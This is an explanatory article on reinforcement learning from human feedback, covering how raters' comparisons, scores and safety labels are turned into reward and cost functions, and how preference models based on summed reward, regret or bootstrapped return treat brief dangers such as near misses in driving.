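# How Human Raters Judge Whole Trajectories, and What Agents Learn About Danger from Their Ratings

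## What raters are asked and what a learner does with the answers

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number after each step, and shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers. For many tasks, nobody can write the formula that should produce those numbers, even when most people can recognise good behaviour, as they can with driving. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), researchers therefore ask people to watch an agent and judge what it did, then fit the formula to those judgments. Developers use RLHF for simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models.

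Suppose a human rater watches two five-second clips of a simulated car. In clip A, the car drives fast, and for half a second it comes very close to hitting a parked van. In clip B, the car drives more slowly and nothing comes near it. The rater picks B. The training method receives only that choice, with no mention of the van.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person compare 500 pairs of clips from a car-racing game, which took about an hour at seven or eight seconds a pair. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), raters saw two cars drive the same route for the same length of time. One stayed behind a slow driver and the other legally overtook. Neither crashed, and whether the overtaking looked skilful or risky to raters depended on how much they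 trusted the car.

A state is the situation at one moment (where the car is, how fast it is going, what is around it), and an action is what the agent does there, such as braking. A reward is the number attached to one step. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A clip, usually called a "segment" in research papers, is a stretch of a trajectory that a rater sees. State value is the total future reward to expect from a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A state can have very low value before any reward has been lost, as when a car is speeding at a brick wall two metres away. A near miss, a dangerous moment that by luck causes no harm, can pass through such states without losing any reward.

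### From clicks to a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent runs and shows them to a person to compare. A neural network, the reward model, trains on all the comparisons so far. It takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and outputs a predicted reward for that step. Nobody supplies the correct reward for any step, so the network has to learn from the comparisons alone. To do this it relies on a preference model, an assumed rule that gives the probability that a rater prefers one clip to another.

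The usual preference model is logistic. Give each clip a score S. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The choice of the logistic curve is mostly a convention. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use the cumulative normal curve instead and remark that the two often behave alike in practice.

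Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the preference model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the rater calls a tie, each answer counts half. Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the rater could not compare.

Suppose each of the two driving clips is split into ten half-second steps, and a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards, as in most systems. Early in training, the reward model favors speed and doesn't account for vans, so it gives every step of clip A 0.4 and every step of clip B 0.35. The totals are 4.0 and 3.5, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 62%. The rater chose B, which had a predicted probability of 38%, so the loss is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. If the rater had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.47. Training now lowers A's total and raises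 B's until B becomes the likelier choice. If A's total falls to 2.5 while B's stays at 3.5, the predicted probability of B rises to 73% and the loss drops to 0.31.

Raters also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows, so a single wrong click on an obvious pair produces an enormous loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a tenth of all answers are random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. This assumption also reduces the influence of a rare, surprising answer that is correct, which matters for learning about danger.

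### What else a rater can be asked for

Raters can give other kinds of feedback besides choosing between two clips. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Three of these are relevant to danger: whether a judgment is relative or absolute, how many values it can take, and how long a stretch of behaviour it covers.

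Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than scores, and the answers were just as useful. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. But a comparison doesn't record how alarming each clip is on its own, so a rater who finds both alarming can only pick the less alarming one or call a tie.

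A score rates a trajectory on an absolute scale. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), expert labellers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, grade three possible five-second continuations of a scene from 0 to 10. The scenes show situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, and the grades are used to test driving systems. Other training methods use a single score for an entire run. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) treats that score as the sum of the run's rewards and recovers the individual rewards by least squares, the method for fitting a line to scattered points. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) uses a grade on a fixed scale and treats it as a property of the whole trajectory that need not split into steps.

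Raters can also give labels, which are common for safety. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask raters for a plain "safe" or "unsafe" because, they argue, people find this more intuitive than a number and give it more consistently. For agents that operate a computer or browse the web, the label usually covers the complete run. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts review a web agent's screenshots and actions and mark whether it succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating itself. An agent that buys several irrelevant products along with the right one is marked as causing side effects even if the task counts as done. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators marked each run as safe, unsafe or failed, and they agreed on 210 of 216 runs.

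Part of that agreement probably comes from the instructions. *LPS-Bench* counts a whole trajectory as unsafe if it contains one unsafe commitment. Chirra and colleagues likewise have the evaluator mark a clip unsafe if it contains an unsafe state at any point, because they expect less consistent answers from people who count the unsafe moments or follow their own judgment. These rules fix how a rater turns many moments into one verdict, so the learning method can rely on them as far as raters comply. But the verdict is coarse, since a run with one close pass gets the same label as a run with ten. When raters only pick the better clip, they get no instruction on how to combine the moments.

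Shorter clips show more precisely where the danger occurred, but people have to label more of them. Half a second of danger fills a tenth of a five-second clip and less than a thousandth of a ten-minute run. Chirra and colleagues therefore collect one label per run in simple environments and use shorter clips where runs are long and violations rare. People also find it hard to compare long stretches reliably, and Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using clips in *PAWS*.

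### A penalty inside the reward, or a separate limit

Whatever feedback raters give, the system must infer a penalty for danger from it. This penalty, called the learned safety signal, takes one of two forms.

The simpler approach puts the penalty inside the reward. If training goes well, the half-second beside the van gets a negative reward, say −1.1, and the agent avoids it for the same reason that it seeks out open road. Kazantzidis and colleagues work this way, and they found that ordinary comparisons did little for safety. Cars trained on them drove well but showed no clear advantage in staying off the grass over cars trained on simpler step-by-step labels. The researchers then asked the labeller to say whether each clip was safe. A preference for the only safe clip of a pair counted as a label of 1, and a preference between two safe clips counted as 0.75. Labels further from 0.5 generally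 affect the reward model more, so safety counted for more. The cars now slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass, but they covered less distance. These results come from ten test runs per method, with feedback from one main labeller.

An agent may still accept a penalty included in the reward, though, if it gains more reward than it loses. At 0.4 per step, an extra 1.5 seconds of fast driving earns 1.2, which is more than the 1.1 lost beside the van.

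The alternative keeps danger in a separate account. The system learns a cost function next to the reward function, and the agent has to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit and "expected" means the average over many runs. If a near miss costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a limit of 0.1 permits one near miss in ten runs, however much road the agent could gain by having more of them. Safe RLHF, a method for language models that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out in brief, has the same shape: one set of labels for helpfulness trains the reward, another for harmfulness trains the cost, and the average cost has to stay under a threshold. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, limit something closer to what raters report. They require that at least a given share of trajectories, 90% in their experiments,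 would pass as acceptable.

Designers can fit a cost function with the same logistic model by reversing the sign, so that the trajectory with the lower cost is favored. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add safe/unsafe labels by treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. They also point out that comparisons teach a system the order of trajectories, but a limit on average cost depends on the actual amounts. Real costs tend to be lopsided, because one collision often leads to more trouble and a few runs turn out very badly. The fitted costs are more symmetric, so the estimated average is too low and a dangerous agent appears to be within its limit.

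### One verdict, many moments

Both forms of signal depend on the penalty being assigned to the right half-second. In the worked example, the loss fell to 0.31 once the total for clip A dropped from 4.0 to 2.5. That drop could come from cutting the step beside the van from 0.4 to −1.1 and leaving the other nine alone, or from taking 0.15 off all ten steps, so that each is worth 0.25. The total and the loss are the same either way, so the comparison gives no reason to choose between them. The resulting agents would differ a great deal, however. The first would keep its speed and stay clear of vans, while the second would learn that fast driving is worth less than slow driving and have no particular reason to keep its distance from anything.

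This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which moments of a trajectory account for its overall rating. Taranovic and colleagues illustrate it with sets of five-step clips whose step values differ widely but add up to the same totals. They argue that this becomes a problem when a system trains its reward model on whole clips and then uses it to steer the agent one step at a time, because the model's values for single steps have not been checked. Labels have the same problem. Low and colleagues note that a rejected trajectory shows that a violation occurred, but not when it occurred or which behaviour caused it. Bewley and Lecue observe that nobody can know in advance which steps were responsible, so they start from the weakest assumption they can find, which is to spread the credit evenly. In the example, this assumption produces the second agent.

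More comparisons help the learner work out which moment raters disliked. If raters also see fast driving on an empty road and like it, spreading the blame evenly across a rejected clip no longer fits their answers, and the learner has to assign it to the moment that only the rejected clips contain. But the learner can infer how raters judged each moment only by assuming how they combined those judgments into a verdict on the whole clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state formally that the cross-entropy loss is not fully defined until someone has chosen a preference model.

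Raters might follow one of three main rules. The first is that they add up the rewards within the clip, a sum called the partial return, so the half-second beside the van is one term among ten. Knox and colleagues found this assumption in nearly all the recent work they reviewed. They propose instead that raters judge how good the decisions were and prefer the clip with less regret, which is the expected reward given up by not making the best decisions available. The third rule comes from psychology. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) reports that studies of how people rate past experiences have found simple addition unrealistic. Under this third rule, called the peak-end rule, raters go by roughly the average of the most intense moment and the last one.

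## The view that raters add up the rewards

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume the simplest of the three rules, that raters add up the rewards in a clip. For a clip of L steps, the score is

S(clip) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_L, a_L)

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The partial-return model ("partial" because a clip shows only part of a run) feeds this total into the logistic formula. It makes no difference when something happens: a near miss counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and thought that a version in which later steps count for less would also be reasonable.

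### Origins in two-second clips

Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train neural networks on harder tasks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, so they had to make the most of raters' time and used short clips instead. Raters needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in line with clip length. The team chose the shortest length at which this held, one to two seconds. The reward model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, and single frames worked badly on the robot tasks.

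A clip that short seldom contains more than one event, so a rater who adds up the moments will usually agree with one who looks for the worst moment. The choice of rule therefore matters less than it does for a ten-minute run.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. In many of the experiments, however, the rater was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so it added up rewards by construction. Agents trained on human ratings usually did as well as those trained on the program's, or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, they did better than agents trained on the game's own score, because the human raters favoured any progress towards passing another car. This suggests that the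 raters were not simply adding up points.

Nine years later, the formula is still the default. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, note that most of the literature assumes it, and Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, call it one of two mainstream models, alongside regret. New methods such as *PrefO2O* (2026) and *UBP2* (2026) score a clip by its summed reward, and *PrefMoE* (2026) does the same "following prior work". *OPRIDE* (2026) applies the formula to trajectories and gives later steps less weight.

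### What a sum makes possible

Habit explains some of this, but the rule also has advantages. A reinforcement learning agent already tries to maximise a sum of rewards. If raters also judge by sums, each comparison gives direct information about the agent's objective, with no conversion needed.

The output is also convenient because training produces a reward for every step, including steps no rater has seen, and any suitable learning algorithm can then use those rewards to train the agent. The agent doesn't have to act while it learns. As *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes, a designer can use the learned reward to label stored runs and train on them with standard software.

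Adding up rewards also lets people judge short clips while the agent learns to act over long periods. Assmus and colleagues point out that two drives that each last for hours are hard to compare. They add that when raters only pick which clip they prefer, many short clips yield more information than a few long ones of the same total length.

It may seem that a sum must bury half a second of danger under everything else, but Lin and Brown prove that it need not. Suppose every unsafe step carries a penalty K, and all other rewards lie between −m and m. For trajectories of L steps, if

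K > 2 × L × m

then every safe trajectory has a higher total than every unsafe one. With ten steps and other rewards of at most 0.4, K has to exceed 8. The worst safe trajectory then totals −4, and the best unsafe one totals less than that. So a sum can represent a rater for whom one unsafe moment outweighs everything else. The required penalty grows with length, though. A ten-minute run of half-second steps needs a K above 960, and the system has to learn this number from comparisons. The −1.1 in the driving example falls far short of even the ten-step figure.

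### Recovering the steps from one score

Additivity helps even when a rater gives only one number for a whole run. Efroni and colleagues start from the concern that scoring every step of a drive is an endless task that people may refuse, and that users asked too many questions about a product may grow impatient and rate it lower.

If a run's single score is the sum of its rewards, each run gives one equation. Suppose each of a car's steps is either fast driving, slow driving or a close pass by a van. A run of ten fast steps scores 4.0, so a fast step is worth 0.4. A run of four fast and six slow steps scores 3.7, so a slow step is worth 0.35. A run of nine fast steps and one close pass scores 2.5. The nine fast steps account for 3.6, so the close pass is worth −1.1, although nobody rated it separately.

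Real scores fluctuate, so the equations never fit perfectly, and least squares finds the closest fit. Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent which learns this way, and explores sensibly, approaches the best possible behaviour. Its total shortfall over K runs grows roughly with √K, so quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the average shortfall per run. An agent could also learn directly from the total scores, without estimating the reward for each step, but in tasks that are hard to explore, the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

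The runs have to combine fast driving and close passes in different proportions. If every fast run included exactly one close pass, the equations could not separate the two. The scores also have to be sums of the step rewards. A rater might instead give 1.0 to any ten-step run with a close pass, whether it has one or five. If each step of fast driving is worth 0.4, a step with a close pass would have to be worth −2.6 in the run with one pass and −0.2 in the run with five, so no single value fits both runs.

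### Failures with perfect raters

The model can fail even when raters follow it exactly. It is identifiable if a learner given unlimited comparisons from such raters, covering every possible pair of clips of a given length, could always recover a reward function that makes the same behaviour best as the raters' own reward function does. Knox and colleagues prove that in several situations the model is not identifiable.

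If raters add up the rewards, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. This does no harm if all runs last equally long. But many tasks stop at success or failure, and then the constant can reverse what the agent should do. Suppose a reward model gives −0.1 to each step of ordinary driving and −5 to a crash, which ends the run. With 100 steps left, driving on totals −10 and crashing totals −5, so the agent does best to crash immediately. If every reward rises by 0.2, driving on totals 10 and crashing totals −4.8, so the agent does best to keep driving. Ratings of equal-length clips fit both versions equally well, so they can't rule out the one that trains the agent to crash.

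Knox and colleagues ran into this with 1,437 comparisons they collected from people for a small delivery game. The partial-return model learned a reward from those comparisons, and the resulting agent scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible play scores 1.

Another problem is that rankings of clips can fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. In Knox and colleagues' example, an agent can take a safe action that always yields 0, or a risky one that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins. The risky action averages −0.5 if the win is 9 and +0.5 if the win is 11, so the agent should take it only in the second case. But in both cases, a rater who never makes mistakes ranks a clip of the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, and further comparisons only repeat that ranking.

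The same thing happens with a car that could overtake on a blind bend. The rater slightly prefers the clip where the car gets past to the one where it waits, and likes the crash least. That order is correct whether the crash is ten times or ten thousand times as bad as the delay, but whether the car should overtake depends on that ratio. In utility theory terms, the comparisons reveal an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes, but decisions under risk need a cardinal scale, which measures how far apart the outcomes are.

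This failure can also occur without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room through one very unpleasant step with a reward of −10 or by a detour of two milder steps. The detour is better if each mild step has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. Raters who compare single steps prefer a mild step to the unpleasant one in both cases. Longer clips would resolve this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build another for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clip. An agent facing brief danger has the same kind of choice, between one short, bad moment and a long, mildly unpleasant stretch.

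Single-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Changing the discount factor can change the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues observe that the best-known uses of RLHF, with language models, have single-step clips.

### Fixed lengths and noisy choices

Researchers usually make every run the same length, so that adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which run scores higher. Christiano and colleagues did this too, but gave a different reason. Ending a run when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn that only from people. They replaced the early stop with a penalty. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, because the comparisons didn't determine the constant.

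With fixed lengths the constant no longer matters, but someone still has to assign a value to the time after success or failure. Knox and colleagues set it to zero and added clips that end early, to give the other rewards a reference point. Their partial-return model learned to play the delivery game nearly perfectly, but the score fell back to −12.7 when they removed those clips. They call the fix imperfect. It assumes that raters also value the time after the end at zero, which may be false if finishing early frees the agent for other useful work.

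The usual answer to the problem of risk is that real raters make mistakes, and their mistakes carry information about the size of the gap between two clips. Under the logistic formula, raters are less consistent when the gap is small, so it can be estimated from how often they give each answer. If the gamble is shrunk tenfold, so that the possible loss is 1 and the possible win is either 0.9 or 1.1, raters now prefer the safe clip to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe clip 71% of the time if the win is 0.9, and 75% of the time if it is 1.1. The gamble is worth taking exactly when raters prefer the win to the safe clip more often than they prefer the safe clip to the loss.

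Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur. Noisy raters are therefore more informative than perfect ones. The result avoids the problem of the constant because raters can compare clips of different lengths, even a single step with an empty clip. But they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other patterns of error would not reveal how large the differences in reward are.

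It also takes a lot of data. In the original gamble, raters would mistakenly choose the safe clip over the win once in about 8,100 answers if the win is worth 9, and once in about 60,000 if it is worth 11. A reward model can pool answers from similar pairs, but these mistakes are still very rare. In simulations with 3,000 comparisons each, Knox and colleagues found that noise made the partial-return model work in one case but not in another. When a risky square gave a reward of 100 or −1,000 with equal chance, agents trained on noiseless answers did badly in all ten test worlds, and agents trained on noisy answers did well in all ten. When the square gave 1,000 or −50, which made the gamble worth taking, both kinds of agent failed every time.

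I find the assumption about frequencies harder to defend than the need for data.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in a language model's answer with removing dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would prefer the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the logistic formula gives the two improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so they can't be used to measure how often raters prefer one answer to the other.

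Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, across more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the logistic curve implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison gives the model trained on amounts an advantage, and the experiment used text rather than clips of agents, but the result suggests that choices alone lose much of the information about how strongly people prefer one option.

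For driving, the equivalent pair would be a scraped wing mirror and a dead pedestrian, since raters would almost always prefer a clip without an accident to either. Christiano and colleagues also allow for raters sometimes answering at random, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. Their model then predicts that raters will prefer the clip with the higher total 94.4% of the time when the totals differ by 5, and 95% of the time when they differ by 50.

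Even with fixed lengths and noisy choices, the total still covers only what happens inside the clip. The car speeding at the brick wall can have an excellent partial return if the clip stops just before the crash. Assmus and colleagues therefore add to the sum the rater's rough estimate of how well the agent would do from the clip's last moment onwards if it carried on in the same way.

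## The view that raters judge decisions and prospects

A rater who watches a car speed towards a brick wall will probably give the clip a low rating, even if the clip ends before the crash. Knox and colleagues built their regret model around cases like this, in which the agent has reduced the reward it can expect later but has not yet lost any.

Take a task without chance, where each action leads to one certain next state. The regret of a single step is then

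regret(step) = V\*(s) − [r + V\*(s′)]

where V\* is state value, s is the state before the action, r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state after it. The bracket holds what the agent got from the step plus the most it can collect from where it ended up. A best action makes the bracket equal to V\*(s), so its regret is zero, and any other action has positive regret.

Suppose the car drives toward the wall for three half-second steps and receives zero reward at each step. Its state value is 0 at the start and after the first step, because it can still brake. After the second step, the best it can do is scrape the wall, so the value is −5. After the third, it can't avoid the crash, so the value is −100.

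- Step 1: 0 − (0 + 0) = 0
- Step 2: 0 − (0 − 5) = 5
- Step 3: −5 − (0 − 100) = 95

The clip's regret is the total, 100. The same number comes from the first and last states alone. Each value in between appears twice, once subtracted at the end of one step and once added at the start of the next, so the two cancel:

regret(clip) = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)]

This again gives 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The formula still includes the partial return, but it now also includes the situations the agent started from and ended in.

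Knox and colleagues compare this clip with another, in which a car in imminent danger of hitting the wall escapes with a scrape. Suppose the second car starts in a state with a value of −5, loses 5 in the scrape and ends in a safe state with a value of 0. Its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, because no better outcome was possible from its starting point. Summing the rewards reverses the ranking, giving 0 for the doomed car and −5 for the scraped one, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will pick the doomed car 99% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would pick the scraped one.

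They turn regret into a preference model by using negative regret as each clip's score in the usual logistic formula, so raters are more likely to choose the clip with less regret. Assmus and colleagues print the opposite sign, which would mean that raters favour the worse decisions.

Regret counts against the decision that leads to harm, even if the harm comes later. In the example, 95 of the 100 points fall on the step that removed the car's last chance to avoid the crash. A clip that starts after that step and shows the crash has a regret of −100 − (−100 + 0) = 0, because nothing the car did by then could change the outcome. A rater who followed the rule exactly would find no fault with the clip, but few real raters would judge it that way.

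The two rules also differ in tasks with no danger. If a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both total −2, but only the second clip has regret. In chess or football, where the reward comes at the end, clips from the middle of a game have the same sum whether the play is good or bad. The rules agree if there is no chance involved and both clips start from the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters that compare whole trajectories because labels based on sums over short clips do not match human judgments, although comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder.

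### Why regret identifies the best behaviour

If raters judge trajectories by adding up rewards, even unlimited comparisons can leave the best behaviour undetermined. Knox and colleagues prove that this can't happen if raters judge by regret.

If a learned reward function reproduces the raters' preferences between all possible pairs of clips of some fixed length, it ranks the clips exactly as the raters do. A clip's regret can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if every action in the clip was a best one. The top-ranked clips are therefore those that contain only best actions, and they are the same under the learned reward function and the true one. Together, these clips contain the best actions in each state, so the two reward functions agree on the best way to behave, even if they disagree about the size of every reward.

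The proof assumes only that raters choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, and choose each clip equally often when the regrets are equal. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers raters who never make mistakes.

Two of the earlier failures disappear under this view. If adding a constant to every reward changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets and so the raters' answers. The discount factor affects state values, so it also affects the regret of even a single step.

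The guarantee assumes that the learner can calculate regret exactly and that raters have compared every possible pair many times. It also covers only the best behaviour. Trained agents usually fall somewhat short of that, so it matters how much worse one mistake is than another, and the theorem does not determine this.

### When a bad decision turns out well

With chance in the task, the simple formula blames the agent for bad luck and credits it for good luck. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by replacing what happened with what the agent could expect:

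regret(step) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. Reversing the sign gives the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the version that keeps the luck as a separate rule, the change in expected return:

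change = partial return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

This equals negative regret when outcomes don't depend on chance. When they do, a rater who follows it judges how much better or worse off the agent ended up, whatever the reason.

A car is behind a tractor at a blind bend. Waiting gives a reward of −1. Overtaking gives a reward of 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and −500 in the other, an average of −5. Waiting is the better choice, so the state value before the bend is −1.

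| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtakes, road is empty | 0 | +1 | 4 |
| Overtakes and crashes | −500 | −499 | 4 |

A rater who judges by regret prefers waiting to the lucky overtaking 98% of the time. This rater has no preference between the lucky overtaking and the crash, because the decision was the same in both. A rater who judges by the change in expected return prefers the lucky overtaking to waiting 73% of the time, and prefers either to the crash.

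Neither rater seems to judge quite as people do. Most people would surely rather see the clip without the crash, and many would still disapprove of the overtaking. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the rating screen can push them towards one or the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote a question for each, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret and "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for the change in expected return.

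The question raters are asked affects what a learner can find out. In the earlier gamble between a safe 0 and an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize of 9 or 11, raters who add up rewards give the same ranking for both prizes, as do raters who go by the change in expected return. Raters who go by regret rank the safe action highest if the prize is 9 and both results of the gamble highest if it is 11, so a learner can tell from their answers whether the gamble was worth taking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. With a lottery ticket, judgments based on regret show that buying it was a poor decision, while the other kind shows that winning is better than losing.

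For near misses, the change in expected return also depends on when the clip stops. If the overtaking clip stops while the car is still on the wrong side of the road, the last state has a value of −5 and the change is −4. If it runs on until the road turns out to be empty, the change is +1. A rater who judges by this change therefore condemns a near miss if the clip ends during it but forgives it if the clip ends just after, even though the regret is 4 in both cases.

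### Raters who don't know the best action

The main objection to regret is that raters may not know what the best decision would have achieved, which they need to know to judge how far a decision fell short. Knox and colleagues list this knowledge among their assumptions and expect the assumption to hold less well where raters have less expertise. Assmus and colleagues use a different model because of this objection. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) add that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people can't make well themselves.

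A rater's false belief can also corrupt what the agent learns. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly on a small grid. The rater wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a clip of the robot moving left. A learning algorithm that uses the real layout and treats the rater as knowing it too can account for this choice only by assigning a large reward to the left edge. The robot then goes there and misses the treasure.

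One reply is that raters can follow regret without calculating it. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best move was usually hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than the sum did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that untrained people already tended to judge by regret. Teaching people to calculate regret in one game did not bring their choices closer to it in a second game, perhaps because the calculation tired them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training quick intuition instead. Intuition is probably good enough for a brick wall, but it helps less with a danger that raters don't recognise, such as ice they can't see.

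#### Letting the rater be wrong

Marklund and Van Roy change the rule so that the rater's beliefs no longer have to be correct. Their score, the bootstrapped return, is

score = partial return + V(last state)

where V is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come. The learner fits r and V together. A rater who believes in the wrap-around grid has a high V at the left edge, so the learner can put the mistake there and keep it out of the reward.

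The score also omits the value of the first state, which matters when two clips begin in different situations. A car that starts in a hopeless skid worth −50 and handles it perfectly scores −50, while one that starts safely at 0 and carelessly loses 8 scores −8. The careless car has the higher bootstrapped return, but the skilful one has less regret.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a rater's goals can be separated from their beliefs under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures what the rater wants over an endless future. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they imagine every future using the same picture of how the agent acts and how the world responds. Then, if r and V reproduce all the rater's preferences, r captures the rater's goals, even if the rater's picture is wrong.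 The second assumption also requires the rater to believe that the effects of any clip eventually wear off, which fits serious accidents poorly.

They tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters who had the same goal, though one believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. With three-step clips, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, where rewards ranged from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the raters' value estimates were larger, and faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The method also works for raters who simply add up rewards, because for them V is zero everywhere.

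This separation has a drawback when danger is brief. If the clip ends before the agent reaches the wall, it contains no reward or penalty, so the rater's alarm goes entirely into V. Only r is needed to express the rater's goals, but an agent trained on r alone doesn't learn the rater's beliefs. That protects it from false alarms but also deprives it of justified ones, so it has to discover for itself which speeds lead to a crash. If raters never see a crash, r may not contain a penalty for one at all.

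#### Extrapolating from what the agent has done

In their model, Assmus and colleagues only require the rater to guess how the rest of the run would go if the agent kept doing what it is already doing. They discount this guess along with the rewards in the clip, and they allow it to be wrong by up to a fixed amount.

That error matters less in longer clips because it comes at the end, where the discount is greatest. If each step counts for 99% of the one before, a one-step clip carries the full error and a fifty-step clip carries 61% of it. But raters can watch fewer long clips in the same time, which makes the estimate noisier. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with total viewing time. The raters in these tests were programs that used the actual remainder of each run as their guess, so the results don't show whether people extrapolate like this.

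A rater who does so may react to danger sooner than one who judges by regret. After the first step towards the wall, the car can still brake, so its regret is zero. A rater who has seen no sign of braking may expect the car to keep going and score the clip near −100. The same rater may underestimate the danger when a car has looked skilful so far. Trust had this effect in the overtaking experiment described earlier.

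Some newer work combines the two ideas by comparing the best possible result with the result expected from the agent in the clip. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a learner that treats every agent as optimal will attribute the results of an agent's poor play to chance. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply this kind of regret to step-by-step reasoning. A half-finished solution to a maths problem has received no reward yet, but a reader can often see where it is heading and what the writer should have tried instead. The paper cites psychological research on how people imagine future outcomes and alternatives to what happened, and reports consistent gains on maths benchmarks and human preference data. Those gains are indirect evidence about raters, because a training method can work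 well for other reasons.

This version of regret is also harsher. For the car that can still brake but probably won't, regret is already about 100 after the first step, so that step is penalized for mistakes the car hasn't made yet.

### Learning the behaviour directly

Regret also takes a lot of computation. It depends on state values, which depend on the reward function the learner is still trying to find, so in principle the learner must solve the whole task again after every adjustment to the rewards. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) in advance and using the best of them to approximate the state values. Training was still slower than with sums of rewards, and the loss was unstable, even though their reward function had only six adjustable weights.

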